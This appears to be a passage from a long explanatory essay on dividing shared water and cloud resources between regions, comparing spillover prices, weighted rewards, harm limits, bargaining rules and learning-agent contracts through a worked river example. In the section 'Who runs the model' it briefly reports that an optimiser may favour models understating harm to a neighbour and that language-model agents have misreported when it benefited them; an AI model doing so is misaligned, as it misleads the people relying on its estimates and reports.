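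In *G6-1.5K-MCB*, Hirasawa, Henry and colleagues (2026) simulated marine cloud brightening across the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. In all three of their models, it held the global temperature at its 2020–2039 level, and most regions had no statistically significant change in temperature or rainfall. This is encouraging, although a real change can be too small to detect. The models' estimates of how much salt would be needed also differed by a factor of 20.

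Mason, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing combinations of regional MCB designed to target multiple climate response objectives*, came closest to tabulating how cloud brightening in one region affects others. They simulated brightening clouds over 14 patches of ocean at three spray rates each, used the 42 results to predict the effects of combinations, and checked the most promising ones with further simulations. Earlier studies had found that brightening off southern Africa reduces rainfall in the Amazon and northeastern Brazil. The new combinations avoided the worst single-patch effects but still dried the Southern Hemisphere more than intended, by an amount similar to or smaller than the uncertainty. A hemispheric average can't show which countries would get too little rain. Predictions based on separate patches could also miss the kind of interaction with warming that Wan and colleagues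 found.

A real trial on this scale could cause the damage it was meant to measure. *Targeted marine cloud brightening weakens subsequent El Niño* (2026), also led by Wan, instead used the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, which UC San Diego describes as a natural experiment. Smoke from the fires had brightened clouds over the southeastern Pacific, and simulated brightening there reproduced the La Niña-like conditions that followed. In simulations of two past El Niños, only the earliest and longest spraying restored neutral conditions, and weakening an El Niño could bring on La Niña sooner. A country spared a flood one year might therefore face a drought the next, which a study that ended after the first year would miss.

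### Who runs the model

Some neighbours cannot check such estimates. Robert Wood, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, told Eos that research on cloud brightening had long been confined to a small group of senior scientists in the wealthiest countries. Poorer countries often have more to lose from a change in the climate, but less computing power and fewer records to show any harm.

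Those who can run a model have reasons to prefer a particular answer. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a joint authority decides how much water A may take. If A persuades the authority that θ is 0, A gains 39 and B loses 88. If B persuades it that θ is 1, B gains 77 and A loses 141. Averaging the two claims would encourage both sides to exaggerate, and would give 0.5 whatever the true value of θ.

Either side could bias the estimate without falsifying anything. A's analysts could measure no farther than 75 km downwind, or run a trial too small to detect a loss and report that they found none. B's analysts could search many stations until one showed a large drop. Either side could also pick convenient model settings. The highest estimate for that one Idaho storm was five times the lowest, and several of the settings would have looked reasonable before anyone compared the results with observations. Idaho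 Power, which seeds the clouds there, helped to fund the study and employed four of its 18 authors. The published range at least lets other people see how much the settings matter.

An AI system could understate the harm to B without anyone intending it. If A's optimiser scores better when the predicted harm to B is small, and it can choose among models of that harm, its search will favour the models that predict the least harm. Language-model agents have also misreported outright when doing so benefited them, as Borah's kings usually did.

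The regions can make this harder by agreeing on the model, the area and the period before they see any results, and by each running the analysis on the same data. They can also test the method by secretly subtracting a known amount from old rainfall or river records and seeing whether the analysts find it. But B's scientists would still depend on A for records of how much water A took or which clouds it seeded, unless they could observe this themselves.

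## Changing the objective and setting limits

Once the regions have an estimate of B's loss, an engineer has to build it into the software that runs A's dam. The engineer can change the objective the software maximises, by subtracting a penalty for each unit A takes or by adding B's benefit, or leave the objective alone and rule out any choice that harms B too much. Each method can bring A to the joint optimum of 40 units in a normal year, but some work badly in a drought.

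### A price on every unit

At the joint optimum B gets 60 units, and the last of them is worth 12 − 0.1 × 60 = 6. That is what B would lose if A took one more. Suppose A's software has to subtract 6 for each unit it takes:

A's objective = 10x − 0.05x² − 6x

Now, taking more raises the score only while 10 − 0.1x is greater than 6, so the software stops at x = 40. The only information it needs about B is the price.

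A *spillover price* is a charge equal to what each unit costs the neighbours. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. If half of what A takes drains back into the river, the price is half the value of B's last unit, or 2.8 at the best choice of 72 units. Any error in the spillover coefficient therefore causes an error in the price.

The price determines how much water A takes, but not who bears the cost. At a price of 6 per unit, A takes 40 units in each of the following cases. If A pays B for each unit it takes, A ends up with 80 and B with 780. If B pays A for each unit it leaves in the river, A ends up with 680 and B with 180. If the price is only a number in the software and no money changes hands, A ends up with 320 and B with 540.

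*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced. At a price of 3, A would take 70 units and the total benefit would be 770 instead of 860. Small errors matter much less, since a price of 5 or 7 would reduce the total benefit by only 10.

Somebody still has to find the right price. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Pigouvian tax needs a central authority that can estimate the harm per unit fairly accurately and make the parties pay. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, show how such an authority could find the price by adjusting it repeatedly. For the river, their rule is:

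new price = (1 − k) × old price + k × what one more unit taken by A would now cost B

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the price changes. Suppose k is 0.25 and the price starts at zero. A takes everything, and a first unit would be worth 12 to B, so the price rises to 3. A then takes 70 units, and the price rises to 4.5, then to 5.25, and eventually approaches 6. The authority needs to know only what the next unit is worth to B, not B's whole benefit formula.

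Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if such a price settles, it settles at the social optimum, regardless of how the agents learn. But the price has to change more slowly than the agents adapt. With k = 1, the price in the river would jump from 0 to 12, fall to 2, rise to 10, and then alternate between 2 and 10, so A would take 80 units one season and none the next.

The authority can also be a learning system. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a tax planner whose reward was the sum of all the agents' rewards. One of their tests was Cleanup, a game in which agents earn rewards by picking apples. The apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, but clearing it earns no reward. With five agents, the planner taxed two full-time harvesters heavily and paid one agent that spent all its time cleaning. The other two agents both harvested and cleaned.

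This is encouraging for a river where one government has authority over every user. The planner could see every agent's actions and change every agent's reward, which no authority on the Nile or the Indus can do.

### Giving the neighbour's benefit a weight

Instead of charging for water, an engineer can include the neighbour's benefit in the reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this with what they call caring coefficients. In its simplest form, with one other agent, the reward is:

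new reward = own reward + w × expected reward of the other agent

The other agent's reward is an expectation because the system may be unsure what the other agent values. In the river, this formula leads A to take (100 − 20w) ÷ (1 + w) units:

| Weight on B, w | A takes | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 494 | 125 | 619 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 420 | 400 | 820 |
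| 1 | 40 | 320 | 540 | 860 |
| 2 | 20 | 180 | 640 | 820 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated workshop. Two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. An agent lost 1 point for every step it took. The first agent learned by trial and error, while the second followed fixed rules.

When the first agent gave no weight to the second agent's reward, it left with the key, and the second agent could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key took one extra step, which lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90, to −33. Any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, was therefore enough to make the first agent return the key. Above a weight of 1, the first agent also let the second use the key first. This lowered the first agent's score by 8 and raised the second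 agent's by 8, so the total did not change.

In the river example, a weight of 0.011 would still leave A taking about 99 units. A tiny weight can prevent harm that A can avoid while giving up almost nothing, such as releasing a flood without warning, but it does little when every unit B gains is one A loses.

Too much weight on one neighbour can hurt another. In a second test, the shortest path to an exit ran through a garden, and the garden's owner lost 20 whenever someone walked through it. When the learning agent gave the owner a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

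Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that penalises harm but gives no credit for help:

new reward = own reward + w × the smaller of (the other agent's expected reward, its expected reward at a baseline)

They used the agent's starting state as the baseline. In one test, agents played with a doll and left it for whoever came next. A reward that counted everyone's average benefit led the learning agent to move the doll closer to most of the others. The version that counted only losses led it to leave the doll in place, because moving the doll would have hurt one agent. In the river, with an even split as the baseline and w = 1, A would take 50 units, since its software would get no reward for leaving B more than 50.

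Shared rewards have worked well in the apple games, where Guo and colleagues' agents harvested several times more with a common reward than with individual ones. A common reward becomes harder to learn from as the number of agents grows, because each agent's reward then depends mostly on what the others do. This difficulty should matter little for two countries but could matter for hundreds of irrigation districts. Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how a system would get realistic estimates of what others value, and how to compare rewards measured on different scales.

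### Rewards that penalise inequality

An earlier approach left out the neighbour's total benefit and penalised the gap between agents instead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. For agent i, one of N agents with rewards r, it is:

new reward = rᵢ − (α ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

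The sums run over all the other agents. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when the agent has more than others. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt. Agents in a game earn rewards at different times, so the team compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

They tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and in a version of the apple game. An agent could fine another, which lowered its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. In Cleanup, the β term led two of the five agents to keep cleaning, and the group collected far more apples. But the method worked only when all the agents had the β term. The α term did not help, since fining an idle agent does not clear any waste.

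In the apple game, the α term worked much better, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined agents that overharvested, and the apples lasted, but the group lost a large part of the gain to the fines.

In the river, only the β term can restrain A, because A starts with more than B. As β rises, A's software would take less water, following 100 − 120β, until the two benefits were equal at about 58 units. Raising β further would have no effect, since taking any less water would leave A with less than B. This kind of reward therefore can't reduce A's take to 40 units. An α term in B's software would change nothing, because B has no way to fine A.

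Later experiments found further problems. When Demir and colleagues added the inequality penalty to their apple game with high and low earners, the penalty was so heavy for the low earners that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a related method, the low earners singled out the high earners and shot them with the beam, which narrowed the gap but made no one more cooperative. Hua and colleagues found that inequality-averse agents did nearly as well as possible on a small Cleanup map but worse than ordinary selfish learners on a larger one.

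Demir and colleagues fixed much of this by comparing agents on how well each did relative to its own best and worst results, and by putting heavier social weights on agents with more power over the others. Both kinds of agent then cooperated. A river would also need the heavier weights, because A has nearly all the power.

### Which division to aim for

The formulas leave open which division of the water is best. These are five defensible aims for a normal year:

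| Aim | A takes | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 40 | 320 | 540 | 860 |
| Each region gets the same share of its own maximum | 46 | 357 | 499 | 856 |
| Equal water | 50 | 375 | 475 | 850 |
| Equal benefits | 58 | 413 | 413 | 826 |
| Largest total, with B's benefit at half weight | 60 | 420 | 400 | 820 |

Moving from the largest total to equal benefits lowers B's benefit by 127 and raises A's by 93. Someone who cares most about the worse-off region would also choose equal benefits, since any other division leaves one region with less than 413. Equality favours A, the upstream region, here only because B gets more benefit from each unit of water.

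The half weight could be reasonable if people in A are much poorer. B's farmers may be willing to pay more for water because they are richer rather than because they need it more. If a dollar does twice as much good in A as in B, counting B's dollars at half their value maximises the good done, and A should take 60 units. Measuring the river can't settle whether to weight the dollars that way.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, note that people often can't state their weights before they see the options. They recommend first computing a set of plans, as Osika and colleagues did for the Nile. The set should include a best plan for every set of preferences the users might have.

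Weights that seem unrelated to regions can also affect how the regions fare, as the land-average objective did in the climate experiment. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) trained twelve agents, one for each large region of the world, in JUSTICE, a model of the climate and economy. In every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chose how much of its region's emissions to cut and how much of the region's income to invest. All twelve received the same two rewards, one for a lower global temperature and one for higher world output.

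Training with 100 different weightings of those two rewards produced 22 policies, none of which could be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. Biswas and colleagues then used the Gini index to compare inequality in emissions across the regions. The index is 0 when every region emits the same amount and approaches 1 when one region emits everything.

A compromise policy led to the least inequality on average. Prioritising the climate led to more, possibly because it restricted emissions in developing regions that still needed to grow. Prioritising the economy also led to more, possibly because rich regions emitted more to increase their output. With an older model, which optimised one measure of welfare for the whole world, the inequality index rose to around 0.5 by 2100.

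The weight on temperature therefore affected how the regions shared emissions, although no reward included equity. This doesn't make the compromise policy fair, because equal emissions don't guarantee equal welfare and the index counts each region once, whatever its population. Temperatures under that policy also reached about 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2300. Because all the agents shared the same rewards, none of them could gain by harming a neighbour, so the study shows little about regional optimisers. Biswas and colleagues call for explicit equity goals and suggest giving each region its own reward.

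### Limits and the prices inside them

A government may prefer not to trade its own benefit against a neighbour's at all, and simply set a limit on the harm. This turns A's task into a constrained decision problem:

maximise A's expected benefit, subject to B's expected loss being no more than c

If B would otherwise have the whole river, it loses 2x + 0.05x² when A withdraws x units. If that loss is limited to c = 160, A can take at most 40 units.

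Learning software usually handles a limit by converting it into a penalty. It maximises

A's benefit − λ × (B's loss − c)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is a number that the software adjusts during training. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an agent's multiplier rises after an episode in which the agent misses its limit and falls after one in which it has room to spare. In the river, it would settle at these values:

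| Limit on B's loss, c | A takes | A's benefit | Multiplier, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 420 | 0.5 |
| 160 | 40 | 320 | 1 |
| 60 | 20 | 180 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

These multipliers equal the weights on B's benefit that led A to take 60, 40, 20 and 0 units in the earlier table. A government that sets a limit is therefore also choosing a weight on B's benefit, even if it doesn't intend to.

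*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the multiplier as a *shadow price*, the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were looser. At a limit of 60, A would gain about 2 for each extra 1 that B lost, so the limit is stricter than the joint optimum requires. If the limit is instead set in units of water, and A may take at most 40, the multiplier is 6, the same as the spillover price.

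*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the highest reward achievable within a limit equals the highest penalised reward when the penalty has the right multiplier. One condition is that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. But software that maximises the penalised reward can choose a policy that breaks the limit. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must visit two areas. With the right multipliers, the agent can earn the same penalised reward by staying in one area as by visiting both, although only visiting both meets both limits.

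The same would happen on the river if every unit were worth exactly 6 to A, because at a price of 6, taking nothing and taking everything would score the same. Diminishing benefits prevent this in the example, but an engineer should still test whether the trained system keeps to the limit. With several learning agents, the equivalence between limits and prices may fail altogether, as *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes.

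A limit on the expected loss also allows bad years. If B lost 100 in nine years out of ten and all 700 in the tenth, the average would be exactly 160. B might reasonably ask for a separate limit on losses in its worst years.

### No harm compared with what

If a government set the limit at zero harm to B, A could not divert any water, even to supply a village with drinking water, because the first unit A takes already reduces B's benefit by about 2. The total benefit would be 700, well below the joint optimum.

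The rule is workable only if the regions agree on a *baseline*, the situation against which they measure harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three baselines for AI systems in general. The simplest is the starting state, but using it means holding the system responsible for changes it did not cause, so A would be at fault for a drought on the river. Another is what would have happened if the system had never acted, but using that would again forbid every diversion.

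The paper compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids penalising the same action repeatedly. But for a dam it isn't clear what doing nothing means. If A's canal is already open and taking the whole river, leaving it open counts as doing nothing, and A causes no harm by this measure. If doing nothing means keeping the canal closed, every diversion counts as harmful.

Two governments could instead agree that B is entitled to 60 units in a normal year, so that A could take 40 without harming B. They could also set B's baseline at all 100 units or at none, as the rival legal principles in the first section do. A no-harm rule doesn't determine the baseline, so the governments would have to settle who has a right to the water before applying the rule.

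For cloud seeding, the regions would also have to agree on whether the neighbour must prove harm or the seeding region must prove that there is none. A trial could take centuries to detect a 5 per cent loss of rain, so the first rule would permit almost all seeding and the second would prevent it.

### When the river falls to 60

Suppose only 60 units arrive in a dry year. The joint optimum is now x = 20, where one more unit is worth 8 in either region. The table shows how rules designed for a normal year would perform (some figures are rounded):

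| Rule | A takes | B gets | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 0 | 420 | 0 | 420 |
| Price of 6 per unit | 40 | 20 | 320 | 220 | 540 |
| Fixed cap of 40 on A | 40 | 20 | 320 | 220 | 540 |
| Fixed delivery of 60 to B | 0 | 60 | 0 | 540 | 540 |
| Equal benefits | 34 | 26 | 281 | 281 | 561 |
| 40 per cent share for A | 24 | 36 | 211 | 367 | 578 |
| Limit of 160 on B's loss | 22 | 38 | 199 | 380 | 579 |
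| B's benefit at full weight | 20 | 40 | 180 | 400 | 580 |

Under either the old price or the fixed cap, A can take as much water as before, so B bears the whole shortage. If A must instead deliver a fixed amount to B, A bears the whole shortage, as the Upper Basin can under the Colorado's fixed delivery volumes.

A percentage share works much better because it divides the shortage between the two regions. The ideal share for A falls only from 40 per cent to 33, and in any drier year the 40 per cent rule would reduce their total benefit by no more than about 7. This depends on the smooth benefit formulas in the example. If a city needed 30 units for drinking water, a share that gave it 24 could be disastrous, so real rules might have to guarantee such needs first and divide the rest.

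The limit on B's loss works well only if the regions measure that loss against what B would have received that year without A. If they measure it against a normal year, the drought alone reduces B's result by 160, which uses up the whole limit and leaves A with nothing.

A price can work if it changes with the river's flow. In this example, the right price is 11 minus a twentieth of the flow, which gives 6 in a normal year and 8 in the drought. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner that chooses new incentives each season, and the agents then respond to them and to that season's starting conditions. If an authority instead used the gradual rule of Maheshwari and colleagues once a season, with k = 0.25, the price would still be 6 in the first dry season and only 7 in the second.

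Giving B's benefit full weight produces the best result without any adjustment, since the software recalculates what both regions need. But this requires data on B's needs during the drought. Giving B a share of the flow requires only an accurate measurement of that flow, which may make it easier for two governments that distrust each other to accept.

A simple share can still be unsuitable where location matters. *On the fair abatement of riparian pollution* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) studies how to divide pollution permits among users of a river, where pollution released farther upstream does more damage. In its example, four users, listed from upstream to downstream, claim 2, 5, 5 and 3 units of pollution, but only 5 units are available. Proportional shares would be about 0.67, 1.67, 1.67 and 1. If each user first passes half of its claim downstream, including what it received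 from upstream, the proportional shares become about 0.33, 1, 1.33 and 2.33. The fraction passed on sets the balance between treating claims equally and reducing the damage downstream, so it too is a moral weight.

### Restraint by one region alone

The main objection to all these methods is that if only one region adopts them, others may exploit it. If A gives B's benefit full weight, A's benefit falls from 500 to 320, and B owes A nothing in return. The water may not even reach B, since a region between them could take all 60 units that A left.

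Experiments support this concern. Hughes and colleagues found that the β term brought cooperation only when the whole group had it, and therefore describe their "guilty agents" as "quite exploitable". In a mixed group, agents without the term can leave the cleaning to those that have it.

B could also exploit A by exaggerating its needs. Suppose B tells A's software that its benefit is 16y − 0.05y² instead of 12y − 0.05y². The software would cut A's share from 40 units to 20, so A would lose another 140 and B would gain 100. B could get a similar result without lying if it planted thirstier crops, knowing that A's software would send more water.

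One reply is that A loses very little by showing some restraint. With a weight of 0.1 on B's benefit, A loses 6 and B gains 125. Even if B claimed to benefit twice as much as it does, A would take 80 units and be only 20 worse off than with no restraint. A can also set a minimum benefit for itself that its software must meet. With a minimum of 300, no claim from B can reduce A's withdrawal below about 37 units.

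A also controls the flow, so it can take more again next season if B cheats. Members of an ordinary commons have less protection, because others may already have used what they left. Hughes and colleagues' apple game offers some support for conditional restraint, since one agent that fined overharvesters was enough to protect the apples. A could respond by keeping its own water instead of destroying anyone's reward, as that agent did. Control of the flow helps only when the upstream region is the one showing restraint.

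A fixed percentage share can also remove the reward for exaggeration, because it doesn't depend on what B says about its needs. Another solution comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares a reward that agents can game to a mechanism in which parties can gain by lying, and discusses rules that avoid the problem. One such rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each party for the loss its participation causes the others.

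In the river example, B would pay whatever A lost by leaving water for B. If B reported its needs honestly, it would gain 540 and pay 180, a net gain of 360. If it exaggerated as above, it would gain 640 but pay 320, a net gain of 320. B would therefore be 40 better off reporting honestly. But if A received the payment, it would gain by exaggerating its own loss, so somebody has to check A's figures too.

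Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, look for incentives that produce the highest total welfare available without leaving any participant worse off or requiring outside money. In the river example, B would have to compensate A for at least the 180 that A loses by taking only 40 units.

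## Bargaining, contracts and shared plans

If region A is entitled to the whole river, region B can pay A between 180 and 540 to take 40 units instead of 100, as the first section showed. A loses 180 by taking less water and B gains 540, so their combined gain is 360. A payment of 360 would split that gain equally, leaving each region 180 better off.

If B is entitled to the flow, A has to do the paying. B starts with all the water and a benefit of 700. Giving up 40 units would cost B 160 and bring A 320, so they could agree on any payment in between. The table adds a case in which each region is entitled to half:

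| Who is entitled to the water | Benefits before trade (A, B) | Payments both would accept | Payment that splits the gain equally | Final result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all of it | 500, 0 | B pays 180 to 540 | 360 | 680, 180 |
| Each region, half | 375, 475 | B pays 55 to 65 | 60 | 380, 480 |
| B, all of it | 0, 700 | A pays 160 to 320 | 240 | 80, 780 |

A ends up using 40 units and B 60 in every row. But owning the whole river rather than none of it is worth 600 to either region, while trade adds at most 360 in total. A government may therefore have good reason to put more effort into arguing about rights than into trading. If each region already owns half, trade adds only 10, and they might not bother with it.

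The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargaining can lead to an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. In *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality*, Patel and Ramachandran (2019) apply his argument to rivers and add the condition that neither side has private information. They think joint or neutral monitoring stations could satisfy this condition for flows and pollution. However, a station can't measure how much a region values its water.

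### Dividing the gain along a river

The range of acceptable payments is wide, and economists have looked for principles that would narrow it. In *Sharing a river*, Ambec and Sprumont (2002) propose that any group of regions should get at least what it could achieve with the water it controls, and at most what it could achieve if the other regions did not exist.

Only one division satisfies both. Each region receives what it adds to the total that the regions upstream of it could achieve without it. A alone could achieve 500, and A and B together can achieve 860, so A gets 500 and B gets 360. B therefore pays A 180, the least that A would accept. A can't ask for more under this rule, because 500 is all it could achieve with the river to itself.

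Suppose a third region, M, lies between them and values water as A does. A and M could achieve 750 together, and all three could achieve about 913. A still gets 500, M gets 250 and B gets 163. B now pays 288 for its water, and 269 of that goes to A.

*Sharing a river among satiable agents* (Ambec and Ehlers, 2008) extended the theory to regions that stop benefiting from more water at some point, as A does at 100 units. Such a region lets the rest flow past, so how much a group can achieve depends on what the regions outside it do. The same division still works if a group that leaves the agreement expects each outsider to act alone. If the group expects the outsiders to cooperate with one another, there may be no division that every group would accept.

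Paying A the minimum also makes the agreement fragile. Suppose B pays a fixed sum each season for a fixed 60 units. Each unit is worth more to A in a dry year, so if B paid 180, A would do better to keep the water once the flow fell below 100. If B paid 360, A would keep delivering until the flow fell below 70.

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero deal with the earlier question of who holds the rights. In their main example, four countries along a river contribute 50, 30, 10 and 10 units of water:

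| Rule | Country 1 (source) | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 (mouth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own inflow | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Each splits its inflow equally with all those downstream | 12.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Each gives its inflow to those downstream | 0 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 51.7 |
| Average of the first and third rules | 25 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

They choose between rules by asking which conditions a fair one should meet. All four rules meet three conditions: doubling every inflow doubles every share, extra water entering in one country doesn't affect the countries above it, and downstream countries with equal inflows benefit equally from that extra water. Only the equal-split rule also gives a country supplying all the water the same amount as the average country below it. Someone who thinks instead that a source country's share should depend only on its inflow,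 wherever the country lies on the river, must choose the first rule, the third or a mixture of them.

For the Nile, the mixture closest to actual use puts only 6.8 per cent of the weight on letting countries keep their own inflow. Uganda and South Sudan each use about 0.7 cubic kilometres a year, but any such mixture would give them at least 4.2 and 9.6 respectively. Egypt uses 81, and the mixtures would give it anywhere from 0 to 83.7. The calculation credits Sudan with 65.3 cubic kilometres that come mostly from Ethiopia, so it can't be used to work out what Ethiopia should be paid for.

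Pollution changes the bargain because A can harm B by sending it polluted water as well as by withholding water. Patel and Ramachandran propose a penalty in "negative water", meaning extra water that A must release for each unit it uses. They prefer this to a tax because no authority above the two countries could collect one. If the penalty were a quarter of a unit, A could use at most 80 of its 100 units, because it would owe B the other 20. If A used 40, it would owe 10 and could sell only 50. B would still receive 60 units but, at a price of 6 per unit, would pay 300 instead of 360.

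Some of those harmed downstream, such as ecosystems, can't bargain. Giuliani (2013), in *Agent–based water resources management in complex decision–making contexts*, simulated a small river system with four human water users and two ecosystems. When one user cut its diversion from 20 units to 14, its benefit fell by 9.48 and an ecosystem's benefit rose from −3 to 24.24. The ecosystem's benefit could in principle cover the user's loss with 14.76 left over, but somebody would have to pay on the ecosystem's behalf, and Giuliani leaves open who that should be.

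### Two groups with one thermostat

If countries cooled the climate by reflecting sunlight, those that disliked the result might be able to warm it again. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, models two groups of countries that want different temperatures. Each group's loss is:

loss = (temperature it wants − temperature it gets)² + z × (own intervention² + the other group's intervention²)

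The number z represents how risky the countries think geoengineering is. Suppose the hot countries want the world 2 degrees cooler, the cold countries want it 1 degree warmer, and z is 1. If they act separately, the hot countries cool it by 1.67 degrees and the cold ones warm it by 1.33, so the world ends up only a third of a degree cooler.

The hot and cold countries could reach the same temperature by agreeing to produce a sixth of a degree of cooling each. This would cut the total intervention to a ninth of its size, the hot countries' loss from 7.3 to 2.8 and the cold countries' from 6.3 to 1.8. Countries that want warming would help with the cooling because Lehmann assumes that several separate programmes are safer than one, as a sudden failure would do less damage.

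The agreement lasts if each group cares enough about the future to resist cheating. In this example, a group needs to value the next period only 0.2 times as much as the present one. If z rises to 4, the minimum rises to 0.29. Fear of geoengineering makes agreements less stable in the model because countries would intervene less without an agreement, so they have less to lose if it collapses.

In the model, any agreement must include both groups, but real coalitions could shut countries out. Suppose two countries want 2 and 1.5 degrees of cooling and agree on the average, 1.75. If they admitted a third country that wanted 1 degree of warming and averaged again, they would get only 0.83 degrees of cooling, so they have a reason to exclude it. The excluded country could then counteract the cooling or threaten to, which gives it bargaining power that B lacks on the river. This assumes that counter-warming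 is cheap and that everyone can see who is doing what. Lehmann warns that incentives would change radically if countries could cheat unnoticed.

### Contracts between learning agents

A payment can be part of a software agent's reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, but each agent still chooses its own actions.

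The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can make cooperation the better choice. Two agents each score −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Under the proposed contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector then scores −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would score by cooperating. Both agents accept the contract because without it they would both defect and score −2.

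Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in any Markov game in which the agents can observe everything, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* has the highest possible total reward if the range of possible contracts is wide enough. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats an agent would not carry out.

They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the game most like a river, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 in reward for every step of delay, and a car loses only 1. The cars lose a little by making way, so, like A, they have no reason to do it without payment. When the ambulance could offer to pay cars to let it pass, the total reward was much higher than when the agents simply pursued their own rewards.

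Two games involved collecting apples. In Cleanup, the other agents could pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed, and in Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with few others nearby had to pay the rest. Ordinary training often led to poor contracts when there were more agents. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore used randomly chosen contracts for nine tenths of the training, so that the agents learned what each contract was worth before choosing which to propose. Contracts then did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where there were enough apples for both agents and hardly any conflict.

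Under the theorem, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, which raises a fairness problem. If A is entitled to the river and B makes the offer, B pays 180 and ends up with 360, as under Ambec and Sprumont's rule. If A makes the offer, it charges 540, ends up with 860 and leaves B with nothing. Capping the payments could make the result fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem either, because the highest total is then no longer guaranteed.

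Agents in these games cannot break a contract, because the software changes the rewards directly. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, studied promises that agents can break. They added negotiations to the climate simulation by Lassen and colleagues and ran it with four identical countries for 70 simulated years. Each year, every country promises each of the others some effort to reduce methane and requests some in return. The countries accept or reject these proposals and then choose what to do. A country that does less than it agreed to may be penalised.

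The table shows the ranges over three training runs, with moderate damage from climate change. Costs include climate damage and the cost of preventing it, but not the penalties:

| Penalty for breaking a promise | Total cost to the four countries | Average effort promised, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 to 89.5 | Not reported |
| Low | 85.1 to 85.9 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | 85.3 to 85.6 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
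| High | 85.7 to 88.5 | 0 to 0.32 |

Promises without penalties achieved little. The countries' combined cost was higher than the 87.1 they would have reached under a fixed policy of equal effort. That policy isn't stable, because a country that cuts its own effort lowers its cost from 21.78 to 21.69 and raises every other country's cost to 21.87.

With a low penalty, countries broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments but still did better than under equal effort. A medium penalty eliminated the violations, while a high penalty led countries to avoid ambitious promises, and some made none. Three runs are too few to locate the best penalty, and the costs with a high penalty overlap with those with a low penalty or no penalty. The simulation also assumes that somebody can impose the penalty. In it, all four countries benefit when any one cuts its emissions, whereas A gets no such benefit when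 B saves water.

### Taking turns and sharing out a pool

Agents can sometimes coordinate without making any promises. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 learning agents. Each agent knew only its own fishing effort and earnings from the previous step, and could not see the fish stock or the other agents. The researchers then showed all the agents the same number, which changed in a repeating cycle, like the day of the week, and had nothing to do with fish.

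In one run with four agents, two learned to fish when the signal showed the first or third number, and the other two when it showed the second or fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40 per cent effort. In a run with two agents and three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on two of the numbers and mostly rested on the third, which may have let the fish stock recover.

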